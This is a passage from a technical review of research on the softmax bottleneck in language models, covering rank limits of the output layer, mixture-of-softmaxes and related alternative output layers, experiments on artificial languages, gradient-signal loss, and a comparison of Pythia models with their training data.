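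Chang and McCallum's first theorem extends this to other linearly dependent sets of rows. Suppose a weighted sum of one group of tokens' rows equals a weighted sum of another group's rows, with all weights positive. Then the tokens in the group with the larger total weight can't all have positive logits that are higher than every logit in the other group. An interior token is a special case in which one group contains only that token.

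The condition that the logits are positive is a little awkward, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output. If one row is twice another, for example, the shorter row's word can still get the higher probability, but only when both logits are negative. Chang and McCallum believe that trained models rarely avoid the restriction this way. For the parallelogram, the coefficients on the two sides of the equation have equal totals, so the exclusion holds whatever the signs of the logits.

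Real parallelograms don't close exactly. If the rows for king and woman add up to those for queen and man plus a small vector ε, then

log [p̂(king) p̂(woman) / (p̂(queen) p̂(man))] = h·ε

As an illustration, Chang and McCallum give ε a length of 0.01 and h a length of 20. This limits h·ε to at most 0.2, so if king and woman are equally likely, they can get no more than 26% each. Giving them 48% each, with 1% each for queen and man, requires an h·ε of 7.7. With h at length 20, ε, the error in the parallelogram, would need a length of almost 0.4.

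A larger hidden state leaves more room for such gaps, but training may not use it. Chang and McCallum compared groups of related words with random groups in three GPT models and two T5 models. The related words were always closer to being linearly dependent, and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-J, with a hidden size of 4,096, did better than GPT-2 Small on words from analogies but worse on words that were simply similar.

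To test the effect on predictions, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two words, such as Paris and Germany, and end with one of them. They kept W fixed and tested on word pairs unseen in training. With a mixture of three softmaxes, validation perplexity was 24% lower than with the ordinary softmax for words at opposite corners (1.75 versus 2.30) and 11% lower for words at neighbouring corners (1.87 versus 2.11).

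The geometry predicts this pattern, but it does not explain the gap for neighbouring corners. The mixture also did better on pairs of dissimilar nouns from a dataset without analogies, at 1.81 against 1.97. Perhaps an even split is hard to learn with one hidden state, because two large logits must match closely. A mixture can give each word its own softmax and set the words' shares through the mixture weights.

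One of the predictions in the paper suggests that the error depends on learning as well as geometry. When the prompt called for a choice between Paris and Germany, the softmax model gave Paris 89.3%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. If the points for these three and Berlin formed an exact parallelogram, Berlin would have about 65%, but at most 2.9% is left for it, so the parallelogram is far from exact. If a more balanced hidden state had the same value of h·ε, Paris and Germany could get about 41% each. Chang and McCallum acknowledge that models may fail to learn the best hidden state even when a correct ranking is possible.

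Chang and McCallum's remedy, the multi-facet softmax, is a mixture of three softmaxes with two additions. The output layer receives a block of nine hidden states, from three positions and three layers, and one of the softmaxes uses a different vector for each of four parts of the vocabulary. They added it to pretrained models and continued training them on ordinary text. BERT, unlike GPT-2, predicts masked words from the text on both sides.

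| Output layer | GPT-2 Small, web text | GPT-2 Small, Wikipedia | GPT-2 Medium, Wikipedia | BERT base, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.72 | 24.06 | 20.34 | 5.870 |
| Softmax with nine hidden states | 18.50 | 23.89 | 20.29 | 5.852 |
| Mixture of three softmaxes | 18.63 | 23.81 | 20.11 | 5.854 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 18.29 | 23.45 | 20.02 | 5.823 |

The full remedy lowers perplexity by about 2.3% and 2.5% for GPT-2 Small, 1.6% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8% for BERT base. On web text, the improvement for GPT-2 Small is about 15% of what moving to GPT-2 Medium gives, and GPT-2 Medium has two and a half times as many parameters. Running time per batch rises from 84 to 138 milliseconds. Chang and McCallum attribute the smaller gain for BERT to the text after the masked word, which often determines what word fits.

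Not all of this gain comes from loosening the bottleneck. On web text, feeding nine hidden states to an ordinary softmax achieves half the gain, even though that layer still computes logits from a single vector of d numbers and so has the same rank limit.

Chang and McCallum also separated contexts by whether the new layer's prediction had several modes, meaning groups of likely tokens with other tokens' points between them. On Wikipedia, 5.85% of contexts had several modes. The new layer reduced the loss by 0.100 nats in those contexts and by 0.022 in the rest, so the average gain was more than four times as large where the theory predicts errors. But because these contexts are rare, they account for only about 22% of the total gain. On web text, their share is about 26%.

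The regular arrangement of the rows also has benefits. On sentences like "Miami is not in Wisconsin but is in", where the model can find the answer by combining the rows of other words, the ordinary softmax had a lower perplexity (2.50) than the multi-facet version (2.88).

### Correct probabilities for the most likely tokens

Interior tokens and parallelograms both result from where training puts the rows. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden size of 2 is enough to make any token the most likely. Their proof chooses the rows rather than training them, and places the points of all V tokens on the unit circle, where no point lies inside the hull of the others.

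Suppose token t should be the most likely. Let h point towards t's point, with length α. The logit of t is then α, and the logit of every other token is α times the cosine of its angle from t, which is smaller. When α is 0, every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows, the probability of t rises smoothly towards 1. The largest probability in any distribution over V tokens is at least 1/V, so some α gives t exactly its target probability, or gets arbitrarily close if the target is 1. The same W works for every context, because only h needs to change. If d is larger than 2, the extra entries can be zero.

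In principle, the rank limit would therefore not affect the output of a model that always picks its most likely token (greedy decoding). But the construction controls only one probability per context. With 128,256 evenly spaced tokens and a target of 50% for t, its two neighbours on the circle would get about 23% each, whatever words they were. Raising t to 99% would also require an impractically long hidden state, about 4.4 billion times as long as a row of W.

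With more dimensions, a model can set several probabilities at once. Take m tokens. The logarithm of the odds between token i and token m is

log (p̂ᵢ / p̂ₘ) = (wᵢ − wₘ)·h

This gives m − 1 linear equations, one for each token other than m, in the d unknown entries of h. If the m rows are affinely independent, which means that the differences wᵢ − wₘ are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any choice of odds. At most d + 1 rows can be affinely independent. Three points on a line are not, and neither are four points in a plane, so some odds are unreachable in the coffee and parallelogram examples.

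The cup of tea shows how this works. Give the toy model a second dimension, with the rows (2, 0) for tea, (1, 1) for coffee and (0, 0) for soup. The target was 0.600, 0.375 and 0.025, so tea should be 24 times as likely as soup and coffee 15 times. The equations are

2h₁ = ln 24 and h₁ + h₂ = ln 15

and the solution is h = (1.589, 1.119), which reproduces the target exactly.

The count covers only the odds among the chosen tokens. If "gravel" is added to the vocabulary with the row (2, 1), the same h gives it a logit of 4.30 and a probability of 65%. Tea is still 24 times as likely as soup, but its probability drops to 21%. To get the actual probabilities right, the model must also keep the logits of all other tokens low.

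Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive theoretical bounds showing that even a randomly initialized output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for rather large values of m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive bounds on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify. They therefore question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

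The LessWrong forum post *neural networks learn bloom filters* sketches the proof. It takes a random W and a random set of m tokens, and solves for a hidden state h that gives all m the same logit. With high probability, every other token's logit is lower. Lengthening h then moves almost all the probability to the chosen tokens, and small adjustments can set the odds among them. According to the post, the proof makes some simplifying assumptions.

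A rough calculation, separate from Basri and Jacobs' bounds, gives a sense of scale. Let the rows be random with length about 1, and let h be the shortest vector that gives each of the m tokens a logit of 1. The other rows have nothing to do with h, so their logits scatter around zero with a variance of about m/(d − m). The largest of V such numbers is typically about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, so it stays below 1 if

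m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

For the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the right-hand side is about 167, far below the 2,048 that Zucchet and colleagues' result allows for the best possible matrix.

The hidden states required are also reasonably short. Giving one token 99% of the probability takes a hidden state of length about 16, compared with 4.4 billion on the circle. Dividing 99% evenly among 50 randomly chosen tokens takes a length of about 97.

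It is less clear whether 167 tokens would be enough. Godey and Artzi measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions on web text and found that it was above 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts. If the unit is nats, a prediction with an entropy of 5 is as spread out as an even choice among 148 tokens. A real distribution with that entropy has a long tail, so it involves many more tokens. A random matrix would probably be enough for most contexts, but the most open-ended ones come close to the estimated limit or exceed it. Trained rows could do better than random ones, or worse if the likely next tokens are related words with similar rows.

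### Limits of the positive results

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi cite both Grivas and colleagues and Basri and Jacobs, among others, for the claim that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice. Neither work is strong evidence for this. Grivas and colleagues found a failure that was rare and nearly harmless, and Basri and Jacobs found that the top tokens are mostly safe. But neither work rules out errors elsewhere in the distribution.

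The errors are clearest in the tail of the distribution. In the example with 50 random tokens, the remaining tokens share 1% of the probability very unevenly. The most likely of them gets roughly 700 times as much as a typical one, only because its row happens to point in a direction similar to h. A model has too few dimensions left to correct all of these errors. This fits the view of Finlayson and colleagues that the bottleneck is a likely source of errors on low-quality tokens.

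All contexts also have to share one matrix. Godey and Artzi's circle works for every context at once, but for only one token in each. A random matrix works for most random sets of tokens, but the words that could fill a given place in a sentence are not a random set. They are often related, like Paris and France, and training on text gives related words similar rows. Training could make the rows less similar for the words that most often need to be distinguished, but this would somewhat worsen the predictions that benefit from their similarity.

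Training may not find a good solution even when one exists. Godey and Artzi trained Transformers on an artificial language that a model with a hidden size of 2 can express almost perfectly, and the models learned it badly when the vocabulary was large. The solution behind Basri and Jacobs' result also looks hard to learn, because computing it involves inverting a matrix that changes with the set of likely tokens. The LessWrong post's author doubts that trained networks do this, and Basri and Jacobs don't claim that they do.

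The same author trained a tiny network on a simpler version of the task, and it learned a different solution. The network received a random set of tokens and had to divide the probability evenly among them, with a vocabulary much larger than its hidden size. It learned to assign each token a small, random-looking set of positions in its hidden layer. For each input, it marked all the positions that belonged to any of the chosen tokens, and a token got the highest logit if all its positions were marked. This closely resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set.

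A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't. The toy network made the same kind of error. Occasionally, all the positions of an unrelated token were marked, and that token got about the same probability as the correct ones. Tokens with all but one position marked got a smaller but noticeable probability. The network was nearly perfect on most inputs, so an average over many contexts would make these errors look small even though they were large in the affected contexts. The author stresses that there is no evidence that large language models use this mechanism.

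## Training experiments that vary the output layer or the target language

Proofs can establish that a narrow output layer rules out some distributions, but measuring how much worse it makes a trained model takes experiments. Researchers have trained models with different output layers on the same text, and ordinary models on artificial languages whose true distribution they know. The results can be hard to interpret because a narrow layer limits what the model can express and may also hamper learning in the rest of the network.

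### Mixing several softmaxes

Yang and colleagues designed the mixture of softmaxes to escape the rank limit. For each context, the network computes K hidden states and K positive weights that add up to 1. Every hidden state passes through the same output matrix and then through a softmax of its own, and the model outputs the weighted average of the K distributions:

p̂ = π₁ softmax(Wh₁) + … + π_K softmax(Wh_K)

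The proof of the rank limit no longer applies to a weighted sum of softmaxes, because the logarithm of a sum can't generally be split into a sum of logarithms. In the sentence about the jester, two equally weighted softmaxes could therefore give "king" and "woman" almost 50% each.

Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They compared the mixture of softmaxes with an ordinary softmax and with a model that averages K hidden states before applying a single softmax. The averaging model has as many parameters as the best mixture, but the rank limit still applies to it because the average is itself a single hidden state.

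| Output layer | Estimated rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 400 | 58.95 |
| Averaged hidden states, one softmax | 280 | 57.55 |
| Mixture of 3 softmaxes | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| Mixture of 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| Mixture of 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| Mixture of 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| Mixture of 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Perplexity falls from 58.62 to 55.97 as adding softmaxes raises the rank, which Yang and colleagues regard as strong support for their theory. But the model with averaged hidden states has the lowest rank in the table and predicts better than the mixture of three softmaxes, whose rank is 23 times as high. The averaged model has about 2 million more parameters, out of 22 million, which may explain part of its advantage. The estimated rank also counts every detectable pattern equally, even those that barely affect the predictions.

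The fairest comparison is between the mixture of 15 softmaxes and the averaged hidden states, since they have the same number of parameters. The mixture's average loss is lower by 0.028 nats on Penn Treebank and by 0.041 on WikiText-2. On the One Billion Word benchmark, a much larger corpus, a mixture of seven reduced perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, which is a drop of 0.14 nats in average loss. Yang and colleagues compared that mixture only with an ordinary softmax, so some of the gain may come from the extra layer that computes the mixture's hidden states. The mixture also fitted the training text better, which suggests that it did more than prevent overfitting.

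They also trained models to predict single characters, using Wikipedia text reduced to letters and spaces. With fewer than 30 characters and hidden sizes in the hundreds, there is no bottleneck, and the best mixtures only matched the ordinary softmax, at 1.49 bits per character. So the mixture does not help every model, but we would expect this result whether a narrow layer limits what a model can express or how well it learns.

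Training with the mixture took two to three times as long in most settings. The slowdown would be greater in current models with large vocabularies. A mixture of 15 softmaxes in Qwen3.5 4B would require multiplying by W 15 times per token, which takes more than twice as much computation as using every parameter in the model once.

### Later output layers

The mixture has helped less in transformers. Chang and McCallum's mixture of three softmaxes lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Small by 0.5% on web text and 1.0% on Wikipedia, compared with 5% for the mixture of 15 in the recurrent network on Penn Treebank. The number of softmaxes may explain much of the difference, since a mixture of three improved on the ordinary softmax by only 0.6% in the recurrent network. Another difference is that Chang and McCallum added their mixture to a pretrained model, whose hidden states had already adapted to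 a single softmax.

Other researchers looked for ways to raise the rank with less computation. Besides Sigsoftmax, *The Quantum Shortcut* (2026) lists Mixtape, which replaces the mixture with a more efficient gating mechanism. According to Izzo, the standard softmax is still the most popular choice for modern transformers.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) changes the output layer more radically, giving each token a signature of three or four numbers, such as 12, 40 and 56 for "cat". The model predicts these numbers one after another, each with its own softmax over 10,240 or 16,384 values, and multiplies their probabilities to get the token's probability. The main aim is to add tokens without adding parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the three-number version correctly predicted the last word of passages in the LAMBADA test 35.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a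 standard model and 30.7% for one with two extra layers.

This design raises the rank limit but does not remove it. A token's logit is the sum of three or four products, each involving a vector of d numbers, so the log-probabilities have rank at most 3d + 1 or 4d + 1. The gains can't be attributed to the output layer alone, because the signatures also change how the model processes its input.

*The Quantum Shortcut* proposes an output layer modelled on the Born rule, which physicists use to turn quantum amplitudes into probabilities. In an idealized version, a state of size N gives a rank of order N², so a few hundred numbers would be enough to remove the rank limit for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. However, the results on Penn Treebank show that a higher rank does not guarantee a lower loss.

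### Artificial languages of known rank

Other experiments vary the rank of the language. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model*, used probabilistic finite-state automata, which are simple text generators with a fixed number of states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol or the end of the string. The generator draws a symbol, which determines the next state.

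They generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. For each automaton, they filled a table of logits with random numbers, one column per state, and replaced it with the closest table of a chosen rank R between 1 and 16. The softmax of each column gave the next-symbol probabilities for that state. They sampled 20,000 strings from each automaton and used them to train and test seven recurrent and seven transformer models with hidden sizes from 2 to 16, for a total of about 15,000 models of each kind. Because they knew the true distribution, they could estimate the KL divergence between automaton and model over whole strings.

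Borenstein and colleagues proved that a model needs a hidden size of at least R to reproduce such an automaton exactly, though R − 1 is sometimes enough because adding the same constant to all logits in a state doesn't change the probabilities. With two possible outcomes, for example, the table can have rank 2, but a hidden size of 1 can be enough because a single number can set the ratio of the two probabilities. For randomly drawn automata of the sizes in this experiment, the minimum hidden size is almost always R.

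They then fitted a linear regression to the results. Each coefficient below is the change in KL divergence, in bits, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that property, with the others held constant.

| Property | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| Expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
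| Number of symbols | 0.22 (not significant) | 2.10 |
| Hidden size | −0.63 | −2.76 |
| Divergence when all properties are average | 8.72 | 13.5 |

Rank is the strongest predictor for recurrent models. For transformers, string length matters almost four times as much as rank. This is partly expected because errors accumulate over a string. Entropy has a negative coefficient, perhaps because nearly random symbols are easy to imitate. Borenstein and colleagues did not tune the transformers for each language, though they acknowledge that transformers need this more than recurrent networks do.

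The coefficients for rank are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that the bottleneck caused the errors. If it did, rank should matter mainly when it exceeds the hidden size, but the regression has no term for the interaction between the two. Increasing the hidden size should also help about as much as lowering the rank, since both varied over nearly the same range. This is roughly true of the transformers, where the coefficients are −2.76 for hidden size and 2.99 for rank, but for the recurrent models the coefficient for rank is 6.5 times as large as the one for hidden size. A language of higher rank also has more independent patterns to learn from the same number of strings, which could make it harder for a model of any width.

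The same experiment could separate the two kinds of limit. When the hidden size is below R, some error would remain even with unlimited training. Any error in a model with enough dimensions must come from learning or from the network below the output layer. Comparing runs on either side of this threshold would be more informative than the overall coefficient for rank. Borenstein and colleagues did plot the divergence against both rank and hidden size, and found that a larger hidden size makes high-rank languages somewhat easier to learn.

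These automata are also tiny compared with natural language. Borenstein and colleagues note that automata used in practice can have tens or hundreds of thousands of states and symbols, yet much smaller neural models do well on similar data. They conclude that a low-rank model must approximate such languages well.

### A target language that the learners can express

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used a known distribution that was meant to resemble natural language more closely. They trained GPT-2 Medium from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used it to define an artificial language. They then trained new models, including GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and a recurrent network, on a million sequences sampled from that language. This let them compare a new model's probability for any sequence with the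 true probability.

The new models underestimated the probability of sequences sampled from the target language, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. Some underestimation is inevitable, because the average log ratio of true to model probability over these sequences estimates the KL divergence, which is positive for every imperfect model. Rare sequences also tend to be longer, which gives errors more chances to accumulate.

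To find where the probability missing from rare sequences had gone, LeBrun and colleagues applied 30 successive random edits to each of 500,000 test sequences, swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one. This produced 15 million increasingly garbled sequences. GPT-2 Medium overestimated the probability of sequences that had been edited several times, but not of the most common sequences in the language. Probability had thus moved from rare but well-formed text to ill-formed text, as one would expect if a model assigned too much probability to unsuitable tokens.

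The softmax bottleneck can't explain this result. The target language came from GPT-2 Medium, which has a hidden size of 1,024, and the new GPT-2 Medium had the same design. LeBrun and colleagues divided the target's logits by 0.85 to make its distributions sharper, but this rescaling doesn't change the logits' rank. Some set of weights would therefore have let the new GPT-2 Medium match the target exactly. GPT-2 Large had a wider hidden state than the target, and only GPT-2 Small, with a hidden size of 768, had a narrower one.

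Limited data explains part of the error. After about five passes through the training sequences, GPT-2 Medium assigned them nearly the right probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sequences. LeBrun and colleagues then trained models on 30 million sequences, using new ones in every round. The error shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the language. The remaining error could come from the optimization method or from the way these networks generalize. A narrow output layer might still have slowed learning, but limits on which distributions it could express did not cause the error.

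In this experiment, models assign too much probability to bad continuations even when the rank limit has no effect, so this error alone is not evidence of the bottleneck.

### One network with eight output ranks

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi trained eight transformers that differed only in the output layer. Each had six layers, a hidden size of 4,096, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and about 2 billion parameters. They replaced the output matrix W with a product AB of rank at most r, where B reduces the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to r numbers and A turns these into logits. Limiting the rank this way avoids a common problem with varying the hidden size, which normally changes the rest of the model as well.

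They trained each model on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. Each increase in r lowered the loss on held-out text, and the gaps were consistent throughout training. The model with r = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with r = 32 after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. The table below shows where most of the improvement occurs on other tests. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity on LAMBADA, and the last column is the average accuracy on six other benchmarks.

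| Output rank r | r/V | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA loss (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.07% | 406.6 | 6.01 | 42.0% |
| 64 | 0.13% | 129.7 | 4.87 | 45.2% |
| 128 | 0.26% | 73.2 | 4.29 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 0.52% | 47.9 | 3.87 | 49.1% |
| 512 | 1.0% | 43.3 | 3.77 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 2.1% | 38.1 | 3.64 | 50.4% |
| 2,048 | 4.2% | 37.6 | 3.63 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 8.3% | 37.3 | 3.62 | 50.8% |

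The 16-fold difference is between the two extremes, and no current model has an output layer as restricted as r = 32. Doubling r from 2,048 to 4,096 reduces the LAMBADA loss by only about 0.01 nats and raises average accuracy by 0.3 points, and at 5 billion tokens the model with r = 2,048 was slightly ahead. With one run per rank, differences this small could be due to chance. The row for r = 512 may be more relevant to practice, because its ratio of 1% is close to that of Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. Its LAMBADA loss is 0.15 nats higher than that of r = 4,096. But those two models have a hidden size of 2,560, so they are much less restricted than r = 512 if the number of dimensions matters more than the ratio.

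*Gradient Bottleneck*, Godey and Artzi's description of the published models, attributes any difference in performance to the effect on training alone. The experiment's design doesn't support that, because a narrower output layer also restricts what the model can express: its predictions must satisfy 49,119 fixed relations between tokens with r = 32, compared with 45,055 with r = 4,096. Both effects grow as r shrinks. The experiment is good evidence that a very narrow output layer harms a model, but it doesn't show how.

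A further test could freeze the network from the published model with r = 4,096 and fit a new output layer with r = 32 to its hidden states. The loss of this combination would be an upper bound on the loss that the limited expressiveness of an output layer with r = 32 makes unavoidable. If the published model trained with r = 32 from the start had a higher loss, the extra loss would have to come from learning.

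### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi invented a very simple language, SpamLang, to study learning when expressiveness is not a limit. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a perfect model would be almost certain of every symbol after the first. They trained transformers with a hidden size of 576 and vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols on 41 million tokens.

In principle, a hidden size of 2 would be enough for the output layer to express the language, and with 576 dimensions the hidden states don't need impractically large norms.

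The models nevertheless learned it badly when the vocabulary was large. Given one symbol, the model with a vocabulary of 16,384 repeated it correctly. In Godey and Artzi's samples, more than half of the symbols generated by the model with a vocabulary of 32,768 were wrong, and the model with 131,072 never returned to the original symbol. They tried several learning rates, but none led to proper convergence for the largest vocabularies. Sharing one matrix between the input and output layers made little difference.

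This separates what a model can learn from what it can express more clearly than the models with eight output ranks do. But it doesn't show that the narrow output layer prevents learning, because a larger vocabulary also leaves less data for each symbol. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurs about 300 times. However, those occurrences come from only about five sequences, compared with 625 per symbol in the smallest vocabulary. The model also has to learn a separate row of W for every symbol. Varying the hidden size while keeping the vocabulary and data fixed would be a better test.

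The failure also seems to depend on the training setup. In their later paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi trained slightly different models with the same hidden size, and an ordinary transformer reached 34% accuracy with about 512,000 symbols. That is poor for such a simple task, but suggests that the model can learn it slowly.

### How much of the training signal gets through

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer discards most of the information in the training signal. For each token in the training text, the slope of the loss with respect to the logits is p̂ − e, where e is a list with a 1 for the token that occurred and zeros elsewhere. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight adjustments, multiplies p̂ − e by Wᵀ to get the slope with respect to h. The network below the output layer receives only these d numbers. Any part of p̂ − e perpendicular to all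 d columns of W has no effect on them.

Godey and Artzi measured the length of this lost part on web text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. It was 95% to 99% of the length of the whole list. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine like the sides of a right triangle. If the lost part has 95% of the total length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, rather than 5%. If the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. These figures agree with the cosine between the whole list and the surviving part, which they found was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

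Most of this loss follows from the dimensions alone. For a random direction in V dimensions and a W with d columns, the squared cosine is d/V on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine is about √(4,096/128,256) = 0.18, and the lost part has 98.4% of the original length. For GPT-2 Small, the figures are 0.12 and 99.2%. Godey and Artzi themselves report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that a trained output layer loses as much signal as a random matrix of the same shape.

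No choice of W could avoid this loss for all tokens. For the e part of the signal, which usually dominates when the model gave the token a low probability, the squared cosine averaged over all V tokens is exactly d/V for any W whose columns are linearly independent. A matrix could therefore preserve more of this part for some tokens only by preserving less for others. This might still be worthwhile, because common tokens account for much of the text. In Pythia 1B, fewer than 1,000 directions contain 70% of the signal, so a matrix designed to preserve them could let much more through. Godey and Artzi tried three ways of improving the signal without redesigning the layer, including a penalty for poor alignment, but all three slowed training.

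We would also expect a large loss of signal in a well-trained model. When the matching condition holds, the output layer removes all of the remaining systematic error from the signal, but no change to h could improve the predictions anyway with W fixed.

Even a model with no error would produce a signal for each token. Suppose the cup-of-tea model gave exactly the true probabilities of 0.600, 0.375 and 0.025. Whenever the text continued with "tea", p̂ − e would be (−0.400, 0.375, 0.025). Over many occurrences of the context, the differences for the three continuations would average to zero, so each one is only noise. Much of what the output layer discards in a trained model is probably noise of this kind. There is more real error to correct early in training, but Godey and Artzi found that the lost fraction in OLMo 2 1B stayed nearly constant throughout training. The fraction therefore can't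 show how much useful information the layer is losing.

Godey and Artzi also compared changing the logits directly with changing them through the hidden state. For the same total change in the logits, changing them directly reduced the loss on a batch of text by orders of magnitude more. But they measured the loss on the same tokens they had used to compute the change. Changing the logits directly can raise the logit of each observed token separately, which is close to memorizing the batch and may not help with new text.

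The indirect route, through the output layer, spreads the signal over related tokens. In GPT-2 models, for the date in "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", this signal also favoured other years near 1907. This seems useful, since a model that has seen one year in such a sentence should expect others. The signal for "May" favoured other months, but also "Might" and "Must", which make no sense in a date. Some of the favoured tokens were unrelated, such as "metry" after the day of the month. The output layer therefore both helps the model generalize and introduces errors, and these measurements don't show which effect is larger.

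The account makes a testable prediction about alternative output layers. If a layer computes its logits from d numbers, by whatever method, the signal it sends back can have at most d independent components. According to Godey and Artzi, mixtures of softmaxes therefore leave the problem with learning unsolved. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment on Penn Treebank, the mixture allowed the signal more independent components. Its 15 hidden states came from a vector of 620 numbers, while the ordinary softmax worked from 400 and the averaged hidden state had only 280. So even comparing models with equal numbers of parameters doesn't separate the effect of better expression from that of better learning.

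### A second path for the signal

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi tried to improve learning by adding a second output layer that copies tokens from the context. It gives each earlier position a weight and adds up the weights of positions that contain the same token, which produces a distribution over the tokens seen so far. The model then combines this with its ordinary prediction:

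p̂ = (1 − λ) p̂_softmax + λ p̂_copy

The network computes λ, the weight of the copied prediction, separately for each context. Because the copying layer selects from earlier positions rather than the whole vocabulary, it can preserve up to 85% of the length of its training signal near the beginning of a text. The ordinary output layer in the same small model preserves less than 1%.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying model had lower perplexity than the ordinary model at every size. At 1.7 billion parameters, it reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast, or twice as fast when attention covered only the most recent 256 tokens. The copying model also learned SpamLang with every vocabulary size they tried. The SpamLang result is weak evidence about the training signal, because a model that can point to the previous symbol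 doesn't need to learn a separate row of W for each symbol.

A more direct test kept the copying layer but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the network, and most of the benefit disappeared. This could suggest that the layer did not help mainly by making more distributions expressible, because the model could still combine the two predictions. But blocking the signal also prevents the network from learning hidden states that help the layer find the right position, so the layer may have become less useful because it copied less well.

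The copying layer did not improve models that predict bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 tokens is smaller than the hidden size. This is similar to Yang and colleagues' result for characters and suggests that the benefit depends on a large vocabulary. But copying single bytes is a different task from copying words, so vocabulary size is not the only thing that changed.

The copying models also predicted tokens better when they gave copying almost no weight. Those predictions came almost entirely from the ordinary output layer, so the network must have been computing better hidden states. A richer training signal could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the copying layer took over some of the copying, which left more of the network free for other predictions. The networks with a copying layer had only 4 attention heads specialized in copying repeated text, compared with 13 to 15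 in the ordinary models.

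## Trained models compared with their training data

If the narrow output layer causes much of the error in ordinary language models, comparing a model with its training text should show some sign of it. Izzo made this comparison for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training corpus (the Pile, about 300 billion tokens of English documents), the order of the training data, and checkpoints from throughout training.

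### Counting what follows each context

Scanning 300 billion tokens for every context to count its continuations would take far too long, so Izzo used a suffix array. This is a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts at each position. All occurrences of a context are next to each other in the list, and a binary search finds the first and the last in about 40 steps each.

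Izzo sampled 83,963 contexts from groups defined by length (nine lengths from 1 to 64 tokens) and number of occurrences (from under 10 to over a million). A random sample would have been nearly useless, because around 99% of its contexts would have had only one recorded continuation. Pythia models process text in windows of 2,048 tokens, and few strings of more than about 20 tokens occur twice. Izzo's sample contains far more short and frequent contexts than a model usually processes, so percentages of it don't describe ordinary text.

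For 20% of the contexts, the total variation distance between model and data was at most 0.0056. In those contexts, sampling from the model would produce an unwarranted token at most about once in 180 draws. In the other 80%, the distance varied widely and was sometimes close to the maximum of 1. The table shows medians for the 12-billion-parameter model, with entropy in nats.

| | Best-matched 10% | All contexts | Worst-matched 10% |
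|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the data | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the model | 0.001 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

The best matches are mostly in templates and computer code with only one likely continuation. Most of the worst are in contexts so rare that the counts estimate the true distribution poorly.

The 12-billion-parameter model also does poorly on frequent contexts with many possible continuations. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the rank correlation between its error and the entropy of the data was 0.81. One example is "@Expose private String", a fragment of Java code that precedes a variable name. It occurs 14,151 times, but the distance between model and data is 0.79. Chance in the counts explains little of this distance. The data's entropy of 5.74 nats corresponds to a choice among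 about 311 equally likely tokens, for which 14,151 independent draws would typically give a distance of about 0.06. Real occurrences cluster in the same files, which adds noise, but probably not nearly enough to account for the difference.

The model's distribution for this fragment, with an entropy of 6.91 nats, is also flatter than the data's, as are its distributions for the three other examples of this kind that Izzo lists. A narrow output layer should make the distribution too flat when the hidden state is optimal, so these contexts look like good candidates for errors caused by the bottleneck.

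But Pythia's training offers a simpler explanation. The model predicts each token from everything before it in the window, so the fragment appears with nothing before it only when a window happens to start there. With 14,151 occurrences, that should happen about seven times in all of training. Everywhere else, the model can use the earlier lines of the file to predict the variable name, and the loss does not directly reward it for matching the average over all files.

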